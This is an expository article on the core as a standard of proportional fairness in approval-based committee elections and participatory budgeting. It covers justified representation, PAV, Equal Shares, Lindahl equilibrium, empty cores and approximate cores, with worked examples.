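# The core as a standard of proportional fairness in committee elections and participatory budgeting

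## What the core requires, and how it relates to justified representation

The core is a standard of proportional fairness for votes that choose several things at once, such as committee members or the public projects a city will fund from a fixed budget. An outcome meets the standard if no group of voters could take its proportional share of the seats or money, use it to choose something else, and make every member better off. The name comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together. There, the core is the set of outcomes from which no group's members could all do better by leaving to act on their own.

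Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) brought the idea to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*. They treated projects as divisible, so that a park or a library could receive any sum, and found core allocations through Lindahl equilibrium, a market in which each voter has a personal price list. The core guarantees each voter at least the utility they could buy alone with 1/n of the budget. For the whole electorate, it rules out any allocation if everyone would prefer another. Fain and colleagues call the general condition, which covers groups of every size, a group sharing incentive.

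The 2017 version of *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defined a core for committees elected with approval ballots, on which each voter ticks as many candidates as they like. Most of the later theory builds on that model.

### The model and the definition

A committee election has n voters and k seats. Each voter i submits an approval set A_i, and i's utility from a set of candidates W is the number of candidates in W that i approves: u_i(W) = |A_i ∩ W|. The Hare quota, q = n/k, is the number of voters who together deserve one seat. With 100 voters and ten seats, q is 10. A coalition S is therefore large enough to claim a set of candidates T if |S| ≥ q·|T|.

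A non-empty coalition S *blocks* a committee W if there is a set T with |S| ≥ |T|·n/k and u_i(T) ≥ u_i(W) + 1 for every i in S. The core consists of all committees that no coalition blocks. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, states the same condition without mentioning coalitions: for every set T, fewer than |T|·n/k voters may prefer T to W. The two versions are equivalent because the largest coalition that could block W with T consists of all voters who prefer T to W.

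The coalition's members compare T alone with all of W, including any seats they enjoy that would be filled using other voters' shares. They give up those seats if they leave, which makes it harder for T to be the better option.

*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example in which four voters fill eight seats, so q = 1/2 and each voter deserves two seats.

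| Voter | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| v1 | c1, c2, c3 |
| v2 | c1, c2, c4 |
| v3 and v4 | c5, c6, c7, c8, c9, c10 |

Voters v1 and v2 block the committee W = {c1, c2, c5, ..., c10}. They are half the electorate, so they are entitled to four seats, and if they propose T = {c1, c2, c3, c4}, each of them rises from two approved members to three. Each voter's share is two seats, which covers half of c1, half of c2 and all of a candidate of his or her own.

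Replacing c10 with c3 gives a committee that no coalition can block. Every candidate v1 approves is now on the committee, so v1 cannot gain by joining a coalition. Voter v2 alone is entitled to two seats and already has two approved members. Voters v3 and v4 each have five approved members and would need six to be better off, which requires three voters. If v2 joined them, the coalition would need nine seats, but three voters are entitled to only six.

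The budget version replaces seats with money. Projects have costs, the budget is b, and a group S controls the sum b·|S|/n. An outcome W is in the core if, for every group S and every set of projects T that costs no more than this sum, at least one member i of S has u_i(W) ≥ u_i(T). In *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) state this definition for additive utilities, where a voter's utility for a set of projects is the sum of her utilities for each project. Committee elections are the special case in which every project costs b/k.

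### Justified representation

Aziz and colleagues looked for weaker conditions that voting rules could meet. Their basic condition, justified representation (JR), requires that in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common candidate, at least one member approves somebody on the committee.

Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that whenever at least ℓ·n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters approves at least ℓ members of the committee. JR is the case ℓ = 1.

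EJR's guarantee covers "at least one" member of a group because a guarantee to every member cannot always be met. Aziz and colleagues give an election with nine voters, three seats and four candidates. Each candidate has three supporters, at least one of whom approves nobody else, so representing every member of every such group of three would take all four candidates. EJR's guarantee is still stronger than it first appears, since one can set the satisfied voter aside and apply EJR again to the rest of the group.

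The core implies EJR. Suppose a committee W violates EJR. Then there is a group S of at least ℓ·n/k voters who all approve the same set T of ℓ candidates, but who each approve fewer than ℓ members of W. S is large enough to be entitled to ℓ seats, and each of its members approves more candidates in T than in W, so S blocks W and W is not in the core.

Committee W in the four-voter example satisfies EJR but is outside the core, so EJR does not imply core membership. Voters v1 and v2 agree on only two candidates, c1 and c2, so EJR requires only that one of them have at least two representatives, and both have two. Voters v3 and v4 have six each, more than the four they could claim under EJR.

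Full justified representation (FJR), introduced by Peters and colleagues, closes this gap. It drops the requirement that everyone in the group approve all of T. If S can afford T, and every member of S approves at least β candidates in T, then some member of S must approve at least β members of the committee. Setting β = ℓ recovers EJR. In the example, v1 and v2 can afford {c1, c2, c3, c4} and each approves three of these candidates, so FJR guarantees at least one of the two voters three representatives. W gives each of them only two, so it violates FJR.

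The remaining difference between FJR and the core is whose utilities they compare. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) writes FJR as an inequality in which the utility of the best-off member of S under W must be at least the utility of the worst-off member of S under T. The core compares each voter's utility under T with that same voter's utility under W. A coalition whose members have very different utilities under W can therefore have a complaint under the core but none under FJR.

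An election that Peters describes for another purpose illustrates this. Seven voters fill seven seats, so each voter is entitled to one. There are four parties, a, b, c and d, each with plenty of candidates, and voters approve whole parties. One voter approves a and b, one approves a and c, one approves a and d, and four approve b, c and d. One possible committee has five members from b and two from a. It gives the ac and ad voters two representatives each and the four bcd voters five each. Together, these six voters are entitled to six seats. If they chose three candidates from c and three from d, the ac and ad voters would have three representatives each and the bcd voters would have six each. All six would gain, so the committee is not in the core.

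The committee nevertheless satisfies FJR. The worst-off member of that coalition would get three representatives by deviating, so FJR requires only that some member already have at least three, and the best-off member has five. No other group has a claim either. For a threshold β of three, four or five, only the ac and ad voters have fewer than β representatives, and they are entitled to just two seats. For β = 6, a group would need all six voters to be entitled to six seats, and all six would have to approve every one of those seats, but no party is approved by all six. Higher thresholds would require more seats than the voters below them are entitled to.

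### What PAV and the Method of Equal Shares deliver

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, picks the committee with the highest total score, where a voter with u approved winners contributes 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u. A swapping argument shows that PAV satisfies EJR. Suppose a group of at least ℓ·n/k voters agrees on ℓ candidates, but no voter in the group has ℓ representatives. Then one of the ℓ candidates is unelected, and adding that candidate raises the score by at least 1/ℓ per voter in the group, or n/k in total. The losses from removing each of the k + 1 committee members individually add up to at most n, so removing some member lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1). This is less than n/k, so the swap raises the score, which contradicts the original committee's optimality.

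PAV can nevertheless fail FJR and the core. In the four-voter election, W has a PAV score of 7.9. The repaired committee, with c3 in place of c10, has the same score because v1 gains 1/3 while v3 and v4 lose 1/6 each. The two committees therefore tie under PAV, although only the repaired one is in the core.

PAV can fail the core even without ties. Peters and colleagues discuss an election with six voters and twelve seats. Three voters approve c1, c2 and c3 plus one private favourite each, and the other three approve three private favourites each. PAV elects the three shared candidates and all nine favourites of the second trio, which gives every voter three representatives. But the first trio is half the electorate, so it is entitled to six seats, enough to elect the shared candidates and its own three favourites and give each of its members four representatives. Peters proved that PAV always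 selects a committee in the core for up to seven seats, and that with eight seats at least one of its tied winning committees is in the core.

In a committee election, the Method of Equal Shares (MES) gives each voter one unit of money and sets the cost of each seat at q. A candidate is ρ-affordable if the candidate's supporters can cover q when each pays ρ, or all their remaining money if they have less than ρ. The rule repeatedly elects the candidate who is affordable at the smallest ρ and collects the payments. It stops when no remaining candidate's supporters can cover q.

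In the four-voter example, MES has v1 and v2 pay 1/4 each for c1 and the same for c2, while v3 and v4 pay 1/4 each for each of four of their candidates and run out of money. Then v1 buys c3 alone and v2 buys c4 alone. The resulting committee is in the core. MES always satisfies EJR, and several cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands use it for their participatory budgets. But it can violate FJR. The committee of five b's and two a's described above is a possible MES outcome, so MES can select a committee outside the core even when k is only 7.

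When projects have different costs, PAV can fail to represent groups proportionally. Peters and colleagues give the example of a town with 90,000 residents and $90,000 to spend. The 60,000 residents of Leftside all approve three projects at $20,000 each, and the 30,000 residents of Rightside approve a single project that costs more than their $30,000 share. The budget covers either all three Leftside projects or two of them plus the Rightside one. The mixture has the higher PAV score, 120,000 to 110,000, so PAV selects it even though Leftside's share would pay for all three of its projects. Reweighting the score can't fix this, because the score doesn't take costs into account. MES can be extended to unequal costs by making voters' payments proportional to their utilities. It then satisfies EJR for approval ballots, and EJR up to one project for general additive utilities.

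Peters and colleagues devised the Greedy Cohesive Rule to satisfy FJR. It finds the group and affordable proposal T with the highest threshold β, elects all of T, removes the group, and repeats. Each removed group's share of the budget covers the cost of its T, so the rule never overspends. It works for arbitrary costs and additive utilities, but it is slow because it searches over groups of voters and sets of projects. According to *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026), Frank and Peters and, separately, Ai have since found other rules that satisfy FJR for approval committees. Becker and colleagues note that these rules run in polynomial time.

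### Checking whether a committee is in the core

To prove that a committee is outside the core, it is enough to exhibit a single proposal T that enough voters prefer, which anyone can check quickly by counting those voters and comparing the number with q·|T|. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every committee in the core, because membership is a claim about all possible T, and 50 candidates have about 10^15 subsets. Core membership is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. Peters credits the proof of coNP-completeness to the journal version of *Approval-Based Apportionment* by Brill, Gölz and colleagues (2019), a paper on voting for parties.

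The difficulty comes from overlapping tastes, as a construction by Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022) in *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting* shows. They start from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose r sets, from many of equal size, that together cover as many elements as possible. Each set becomes a candidate, and each element becomes a voter who has no representative and joins a deviation if it includes a set containing that element. A second bloc of voters approves all these candidates but already has r − 1 representatives, so its members join only if the deviation includes at least r of the candidates.

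If some r sets cover every element, the resulting coalition needs only about 73% of its entitlement to fund its proposal. If the best r sets cover only about 63% of the elements, every coalition needs nearly its full entitlement or more. Distinguishing these cases is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can estimate a committee's distance from the core to within a factor of 1 + 1/e ≈ 1.37. The exact problem remains hard even when each voter approves at most six candidates and each candidate has at most two supporters.

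Replacing the core with the weaker EJR does not help, because Aziz and colleagues showed that checking EJR is also coNP-complete. However, some stronger conditions are easier to check. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) surveys strengthened versions of EJR, FJR and the core that can be checked in polynomial time.

### Which groups deserve protection

Unlike JR and EJR, which protect voters who agree on particular candidates, the core protects any group that is large enough, whatever its members have in common.

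One argument for the core's wider protection is Skowron's observation that the large cohesive groups EJR protects are rare in practice, so EJR often fails to exclude disproportional outcomes. Voters v1 and v2 agree on most of what they want, and it seems arbitrary for them to lose a claim to a third representative because one prefers c3 and the other c4. Munagala and colleagues also interpret the core in terms of taxes. If each voter's share of the budget is a tax contribution, an outcome is in the core when no group of taxpayers could have spent its own money in a way that made all of its members better off. People can have that complaint without a shared identity, and an organiser does not have to know in advance which groups exist. This matters when the relevant group is parents or cyclists scattered across every district of a city.

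Aziz and colleagues, however, judged the core "too demanding", because none of the rules they studied always produced a core committee even where one existed. That objection is much weaker for approval-based committees now that Becker and colleagues have proved that a core committee always exists. It remains strong for general additive utilities, where the core can be empty but the Greedy Cohesive Rule still satisfies FJR. In that setting, a city that wants to guarantee its residents something in advance has reason to choose FJR over the core.

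A deeper objection to the core is that it can rule out equal outcomes. In the election with six voters and twelve seats, PAV gives every voter three representatives, but this committee is not in the core. A core outcome gives each voter in the first trio four representatives and each voter in the second trio two. Many people would call the equal committee fairer. The defence of the core is that the equal committee gives the first trio only a quarter of the seats for half the votes, and that its members should not forfeit the rest because they are easy to please. The conflict is general. Peters reports earlier results that the core cannot be guaranteed by any rule that always favours a more equal distribution of utilities, or by any rule that looks only at utilities. FJR also rules out the equal committee in this election, while EJR permits it. The choice between them depends in part on whether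 proportionality is about voters' satisfaction or about how much of the committee their votes control.

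## When projects can be partly funded

The core is easiest to achieve when each project can receive any amount of money. National budgets are usually divided this way between areas such as defence and education. Under this condition, a core allocation always exists, and for many kinds of preferences a computer can find one quickly.

In the model of Fain and colleagues, an allocation of a budget B to m projects is a list of non-negative amounts x = (x_1, ..., x_m) that add up to at most B. Each voter's utility is concave, so an extra dollar on a project never adds more than the dollar before it. In the simplest case, utility is linear, so voter i gets utility v_ij from each dollar spent on project j, and u_i(x) is the sum of v_ij·x_j over all projects. As before, a group S can block x using its share of the budget, |S|·B/n.

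Giving each voter B/n to spend alone does not always produce a core allocation. Suppose half the voters get a utility of 3 from each dollar spent on project 1, the other half get 3 from each dollar spent on project 2, and everyone gets 2 from each dollar spent on project 3. Voters spending alone would put half the budget into each of the first two projects, giving each voter a utility of 1.5B. Spending the whole budget on project 3 would give each voter 2B. No voter chooses project 3 alone because each considers only their own benefit from a dollar and ignores the benefit to others.

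### Lindahl equilibrium

Personal prices correct the mistake. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed personalised taxes for public goods in 1919, and Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, turned the idea into the equilibrium that Fain and colleagues use. Voter i has B/n to spend and faces a price p_ij for each dollar of funding that project j receives. An allocation x and a set of prices form a Lindahl equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

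1. For every voter i, no allocation that i can afford with B/n at i's own prices gives i more utility than x.
2. No other allocation would earn more profit for an imaginary producer who collects all the voters' payments and spends one dollar for each dollar of funding supplied.

The first condition means that voters with different tastes and prices all choose the same x. The second requires that, for each project, the prices of all n voters add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the project receives money. If the sum were more than 1, the producer could earn unlimited profit by expanding the project, and if it were less than 1 for a funded project, the producer would gain by cutting it. So p_ij is the fraction of project j's funding that comes from voter i. Nobody actually pays these prices, which are used only to identify x.

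In the example, putting everything into project 3 is an equilibrium. Each voter's price is 1/n for project 3, 1.5/n for their favourite and zero for the project they do not value. Voters get the same utility per unit of money from their favourite as from project 3, so they have no reason to switch.

Foley proved that an equilibrium exists when every voter gains from extra spending on every project. He also gave a short proof that it lies in the core. Suppose that x is an equilibrium and that a group S blocks it with an allocation z that costs at most |S|·B/n.

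- Each member of S prefers z to x. Since x is the best that the member can buy with B/n, z must cost that member more than B/n at his or her own prices.
- Adding this up over the group, the members' payments for z would come to more than |S|·B/n.
- But for each dollar that z spends, the prices of all voters add up to at most 1. No price is negative, so the members' prices alone also add up to at most 1.
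- The members' payments for z therefore come to no more than z costs, which is at most |S|·B/n. This contradicts the second step, so no group can block x.

The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the utilities. An equilibrium still has to be found, but Foley's existence proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no efficient way to compute one.

### Maximising the sum of log utilities

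Fain and colleagues showed that, for linear utilities, the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximise the sum of log u_i(x). This is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash welfare.

To see why, consider a small increase in x_j, which raises the sum of logs at a rate equal to the sum over voters of v_ij/u_i(x). At the maximum, this rate must be the same number, λ, for every funded project and no higher than λ for any other, since otherwise moving money between projects would increase the sum. Multiplying each project's rate by x_j and adding over projects gives λB. Each voter contributes exactly 1 to this total, so λB = n, and λ = n/B.

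Let p_ij = (B/n)·v_ij/u_i(x). The prices for each project add up to B/n times its rate. This sum is at most 1, and equals 1 if the project receives funding, so the profit condition holds. Voter i's payments for x total B/n. Since i's prices are proportional to i's valuations, every way of spending B/n on projects that i values gives i the same utility, so i cannot afford anything better than x.

Suppose nine of ten voters want only project 1 and the tenth wants only project 2. The sum of logs is 9·log x_1 + log x_2, which is highest when project 1 gets 90% of the money and project 2 gets 10%. Each of the nine pays a ninth of project 1's funding, and the tenth voter pays all of project 2's. Max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, would split the money 50/50. The nine would block that split because they could put their own 90% of the budget into project 1.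 Maximising total utility would give project 1 everything, and the tenth voter would block that.

A simple procedure also finds the equilibrium. It starts with some money on every project, and in each round every voter divides B/n among the projects in proportion to the utility he or she got from each project in the previous round. In the three-project example, project 3's share of the budget rises from 33% to 40%, then to 47%, and approaches 100%. The information theorist Thomas Cover described this procedure in 1984 for choosing investments, but for almost forty years nobody had a bound on how fast it converges. In *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Kroer and Peters (2025) show that after t rounds the sum of logs, with each voter's term weighted by his or her budget, is within B·log(m)/t of its maximum. The exact equilibrium shares may be irrational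 numbers. Kroer and Peters give an election with four voters and three projects in which one project's share is (7 − √17)/16, about 18%.

Linear utilities are not always realistic, since the tenth million spent on a park is probably worth less than the first. Fain and colleagues therefore allow utilities of the form Σ_j v_ij·f_j(x_j), where each f_j is increasing and concave, and x·f_j′(x) starts at zero and rises with x. Roughly, utility must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of spending. Maximising the sum of log utilities no longer guarantees an outcome in the core in general. For example, if two equally large groups want different projects, and utility is x_1 for one group and √x_2 for the other, maximising this sum splits the money 2:1, although each group is entitled to half. Fain and colleagues correct the objective for the curvature of the f_j and obtain a convex program, which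 standard methods solve efficiently.

*Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) later proved that equilibria maximise Nash welfare for all concave utilities that double when all spending doubles. For other concave utilities, an equilibrium achieves at least (1/e)^(1/e), or about 69%, of the maximum Nash welfare, and no better guarantee is possible.

### Projects with a maximum cost

Most projects on a participatory budgeting ballot have a price, and money beyond that price is useless. This cap on useful funding violates the growth condition, because utility stops rising once the project is fully funded. Maximising Nash welfare with the caps added as constraints can produce an outcome outside the core.

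Kroer and Peters show this with three voters who each have $2. Voters 1 and 2 both like a shared project that can absorb at most $3, and each also likes a private project. Voter 3 likes only a fourth project. Maximising Nash welfare gives $3 to the shared project and $3 to voter 3's project. But voters 1 and 2 control $4, which would pay for the shared project and leave 50 cents for each of their private ones, so both would gain. Maximising Nash welfare penalises them for agreeing on a project, much as PAV does in committee elections. In equilibrium, they split the cost of the shared project and spend their remaining 50 cents each on their private projects, and voter 3's project gets $2.

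Fain and colleagues had a heuristic for capped projects and an approximation whose error grows with the logarithm of B divided by the smallest cap. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could find an equilibrium. Kroer and Peters answered yes, to any desired precision. Their convex program chooses b_ij, the amount that voter i contributes to project j, so that x_j is the sum of the contributions to j. It maximises the sum of

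b_ij·(log v_ij − log(b_ij/x_j))

over all voters and the projects they value, subject to each voter's budget and each project's cap. The formula rewards contributions to projects that a voter values highly and for which others pay most of the cost. After a harmless rescaling of the valuations, every optimal solution is an equilibrium with prices b_ij/x_j. This also proves that an equilibrium exists with caps, and with voters who value some projects at zero, neither of which Foley's theorem covered. The program is practical too. On real participatory budgeting data, the slowest case was a Warsaw election with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, which took 822 seconds to solve.

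Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, correct Nash welfare more directly for approval ballots. They reduce the weight of popular candidates that are already fully funded, so that supporters of these candidates lose less of their claim to others. In the three-voter example, giving the shared project a weight of one half makes the equilibrium maximize the reweighted Nash welfare. They prove that suitable weights exist whenever every group of voters approves more candidates than its share could fund, and that every such solution is also optimal for Kroer and Peters's program.

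When projects have funding caps, the core can leave important choices open. Suppose two voters have $1 each, and each likes a shared project capped at $1 as well as a private project of their own. After funding the shared project they have $1 left, and Kroer and Peters show that any division of it between the private projects is an equilibrium. Even if voter 1's project gets the whole dollar, voter 2 has no complaint under the core, since he could not do better with his own dollar. Kroer and Peters's program selects the equal split, but the core does not require it.

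### The Stanford elections

Fain and colleagues used seven elections from Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform to test how far core allocations differ from ordinary ones. The elections had between 200 and 3,000 voters and at most 30 projects, and a voter could typically approve four or five. They gave each voter a utility of 1 for each approved project that was fully funded and a proportional fraction for each that was partly funded. They added slight random noise to the votes to stop their heuristic from cycling, then used it to compute near-exact core allocations.

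They compared these with the allocations that maximise total utility, which fund projects in order of votes per dollar. To get whole projects, they ranked the projects by the fraction funded or by votes per dollar, then went down each list and funded every project that still fitted within the budget. The two methods chose the same projects in almost all of the elections, including Boston's, which had a budget of $1 million. The last two columns give the fraction of each project's cost that the divisible allocations cover.

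| Project | Cost | Votes | Core | Maximum total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free wifi | $119,000 | 2,054 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Water bottle refill stations | $260,000 | 1,794 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bike-share extensions | $101,600 | 737 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road resurfacing | $100,000 | 611 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bike lanes | $200,000 | 771 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Running track | $240,000 | 672 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Dance studio | $286,000 | 759 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
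| Gym renovations | $475,000 | 1,044 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Park renovation | $280,000 | 546 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Green renovation | $250,000 | 452 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

After rounding, both methods fund the first five projects. Before rounding, however, they allocate 19% of the budget differently, and the core allocation spends most of that 19% on the dance studio and the gym. Part of the similarity in the final lists therefore comes from rounding, which also does not guarantee that the final list is in the core for whole projects.

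Fain and colleagues found the match surprising, since it is easy to construct elections in which maximising total utility gives nothing to a sizeable minority who want entirely different things from the majority. They suggest that the actual voters' preferences may have been close to independent across projects, so that no such minority existed. In a model with independent approvals, equal costs and a very large electorate, they prove that maximising total utility gives an approximate core outcome, provided that the average voter's utility is high enough. This explanation is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the same match in cities with sharp divisions between neighbourhoods or communities.

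The result also has little bearing on the rule that most cities use, which ranks projects by votes alone. In Boston, that rule would have funded the wifi, the refill stations, the gym and the bike-share extensions, but left out two of the five projects that the other methods agree on. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Participatory Budgeting* that ranking by votes maximises total utility only if a voter's utility is the amount of money spent on projects they approve. They compared greedy rules with the Method of Equal Shares in seven large Polish cities. The outcomes were similar when utility was measured by the number of approved projects funded, as in the Stanford experiment, but differed significantly when it was measured by the money spent on them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) found that Equal Shares did better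 than ranking by votes on every fairness measure across 35 elections, with slightly lower total satisfaction. Equal Shares is not a core rule, but these comparisons cast doubt on whether ranking by votes is fair.

### Free riding

Computing a core allocation requires knowing what voters want, and voters can gain by lying about it. Fain and colleagues illustrate this with a free rider. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 1. Nine value only project 1, while the tenth gets utility 1/3 from project 1 and 2/3 from project 2. If everyone is honest, project 1 receives the whole budget and the tenth voter's utility is 1/3. If she claims to value only project 2, the other voters' shares still give project 1 90% of the budget, project 2 gets the remaining 10%, and her utility rises to about 0.37.

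Her gain is 1/(3n), which approaches zero as the electorate grows, but a large electorate does not always make the gain small. If all voters but two are indifferent between the projects, those two decide the outcome however many others there are. Suppose one values the projects at 1/3 and 2/3, and the other at 2/3 and 1/3. If both report honestly, the budget is split equally and each gets a utility of 1/2. By exaggerating her preference, one of them can move the whole budget to her favourite project and get 2/3.

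Fain and colleagues reply that such lies require precise knowledge of everyone else's preferences. In a large electorate, a voter who knows only the distribution from which those preferences come gains almost nothing by lying. To guard against well-informed liars too, they built a randomised mechanism using a tool from differential privacy, the study of how to release data without exposing individuals. The mechanism gives each allocation x a score q(x) for how close it comes to maximising Nash welfare, and draws an allocation with probability proportional to e^(εq(x)). One voter's report can change any score by at most 1, so it barely shifts the probabilities. Lying can raise a voter's expected utility by at most e^(2ε) − 1. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the result is approximately in the core.

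The guarantee requires linear utilities, or others that double when spending doubles, so it does not cover capped projects like those in the Stanford elections. The number of projects must also be small compared with √n, and in practice the electorate would have to be enormous. Suppose there are ten projects, no utility exceeds 1, and ε = 0.05, which limits the gain from lying to about 0.1. The bound on the distance from the core is then about 6 for a million voters, which is too large to guarantee anything, and it falls to 0.1 only at around ten billion voters. The mechanism may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the result is best read as a proof that fairness and honesty are compatible as the number of voters grows without limit.

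Kroer and Peters cite proofs that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule whose outcomes are always efficient and in the core, with or without caps, even if voters only approve or disapprove of projects. A rule can prevent this if it gives up some efficiency. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies a rule under which no voter can gain by lying and every group of like-minded voters has influence in proportion to its size, but which sometimes misses changes that would benefit some voters and hurt nobody.

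## Indivisible projects: empty cores and approximate ones

When a city must fund each project in full or not at all, the core can be empty. Suppose six voters elect three of six candidates, so any two voters deserve one seat. Three of the voters care only about a, b and c, and have additive utilities:

| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The other three voters have the same cyclic preferences over d, e and f. With only three seats, one trio must get at most one of its candidates. Suppose the first trio gets only a. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer c to a, and as two of the six voters they can claim one seat, so they block the committee. The same happens with b or c because the preferences are cyclic, and if a trio gets no seat, any two of its members can block with any of its candidates. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain,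 Munagala and Shah, 2018) gives a version with a single trio, a budget of 3 and three projects that cost 2 each. The budget covers only one project, and two voters can always use their share of 2 to pay for another that they both prefer.

Voters cannot express this cycle with approval ballots. If each voter approved their top two, electing candidate a would satisfy voters 1 and 3. Only voter 2 would still have a complaint, but one voter deserves only half a seat.

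The same example works with ranked ballots if voters rank all six candidates, put the other trio's favourites last, and judge a committee by its best member. Pierczyński and Skowron (2021), in *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains*, proved that the core is non-empty for rankings with enough structure, such as single-peaked preferences, where the candidates stand in a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite. Familiar rules can still elect committees outside the core in such cases. In one of their examples, 60 voters fill two seats by Single Transferable Vote, the ranked system that Ireland uses. The rule eliminates candidate c first and elects d and e, although 30 voters, enough for one seat, prefer c to both.

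The core can also be empty with approval ballots if each supporter values a project at its cost, a common assumption in participatory budgeting. Suppose three voters share a $12 budget, so each voter's share is $4. Each pair of voters approves a $7 project that the third does not. Each voter also approves two projects that no one else does, costing $1 and $4.

- If the city funds none of the shared projects, nobody gets more than $5 of value. Any two voters can pool $8 and buy their $7 project.
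- At most one shared project fits. Suppose it is the one for voters 1 and 2, which leaves $5. If voter 3 gets less than $4 of value, voter 3 can leave alone and buy the $4 project.
- If voter 3 gets $4 or more, at most $1 remains, so voter 1 or voter 2 has only the $7 project. Say it is voter 1. Voters 1 and 3 can spend their $8 on their own shared project and voter 1's $1 project. Voter 1 goes from $7 to $8, and voter 3 from at most $5 to $7.

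### An additive allowance

Fain, Munagala and Shah asked how much slack would guarantee a stable outcome. In their main definition of the core, a deviating group S may choose any outcome c′ that was open to the whole electorate, but its members count only a fraction |S|/n of the utility. The usual definition, which we have used so far and which they treat in an appendix, scales down the group's budget instead. Scaling utility still makes sense when there is no budget to divide, for example when a town must choose one option on each of several issues.

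No exact guarantee is possible here either. If two voters want different projects and only one fits, the loser has nothing and can claim half of something. Fain and colleagues therefore scale utilities so that each voter's favourite single project is worth 1, and call c a (δ, α)-core outcome if no group S has an alternative c′ with

(|S|/n)·u_i(c′) ≥ (1 + δ)·u_i(c) + α

for all its members, strictly for at least one. The slack they need depends on which combinations of projects are feasible.

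| Constraint | Example | δ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matroid | One option per issue, or k seats | 0 | 2 |
| Matching | Pairings in which nobody appears twice | Any constant up to 1 | 8 + 6/δ |
| Packing | One or more budgets | Any constant below 1 | Roughly logarithmic |

For a single budget, the logarithm in the last row is at most log(total cost of all projects / budget), up to smaller terms. If the budget covers a large fraction of the proposals, α is close to a constant, though the constant grows quickly as δ shrinks. The budget must also be large compared with the cost of any one project. For the usual budget-share core with approval ballots, they prove a similar bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of seats.

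The matroid result comes from a modified version of Nash welfare, the product of voters' utilities. Maximising the ordinary product can give very disproportionate outcomes when projects are indivisible, because a single voter with zero utility makes the product zero. Suppose 20 voters decide ten yes-or-no issues. Ten voters each care about a different issue and want a yes on it. The other ten want a no on everything, and get utility 1 from each no and 1/10 from each yes. Maximising Nash welfare requires a yes on all ten issues, since any no would leave one voter with zero utility. The ten voters who want no then get a utility of 1 each. They would get 10 each if every issue were decided their way, so their scaled claim, as half of the voters, is 5.

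Fain and colleagues add 1 to each utility first and maximise F(c) = Σ ln(1 + u_i(c)). A local optimum, where no swap of one chosen project for another raises F, is enough:

1. Removing project j costs voter i at most u_ij/u_i(c) in F. Over all chosen projects that comes to at most 1 per voter, or n in total.
2. Suppose S blocks c with c′ despite a slack of 2. A standard property of matroids lets one pair each project in c with one in c′ so that every swap is feasible.
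3. After the removal, adding project j′ from c′ gains voter i at least u_ij′/(u_i(c) + 2). One unit of the 2 comes from the smoothing, and the other from the new project, which is worth at most 1.
4. Over all of c′, each member of S gains at least u_i(c′)/(u_i(c) + 2). Blocking makes this at least n/|S|, and more for someone, so the group's gains exceed n.
5. Total gains exceed total losses, so some swap raises F, which contradicts local optimality.

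A search that ignores very small improvements runs in polynomial time and gives 2 + ε.

A slack of 2 is harmless for a group that expects twenty representatives, but it leaves small groups with no protection. In a k-seat approval election, the left-hand side of the inequality is at most k·|S|/n, the number of seats that S deserves, so a group entitled to two seats or fewer can never object. Fain and colleagues show that no slack below 1 always works. The budget-share definition with a slack of 1 is essentially the core up to one.

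### Larger gains or larger coalitions

Most later work goes back to budget shares and relaxes the core by a multiplicative factor, in one of two ways.

With a utility factor α, a coalition may object to W only if its share of the budget covers some T with u_i(T) > α·u_i(W) for every member. When utilities are additive, no finite α guarantees an outcome without objections. If the values 2, 1 and 0 in the six-voter example become M², M and 1, then whichever candidate a trio gets, two of its members can multiply their utility by M, and M can be arbitrarily large. *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing* (Munagala, Shen and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares T with W plus one extra candidate q. An objection counts only if u_i(T) > α·u_i(W ∪ {q}) for every member and every possible q. The candidate q is not elected, and including it in the comparison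 only rules out objections that one extra seat would remove.

A coalition-size factor γ increases the number of voters needed to block an outcome without changing how much each of them must gain. W passes if, for every T, fewer than γ·n·cost(T)/b voters prefer T, where b is the budget. This is equivalent to dividing each voter's share of the budget by γ. The test requires only each voter's ranking of outcomes, not numerical utilities.

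The two approximations can give very different results for the same committee. A voter who has ten representatives and could have eleven counts fully as an objector under the coalition-size version, but not at all under a utility factor of 2, because eleven is less than twice ten.

### From a lottery to one committee

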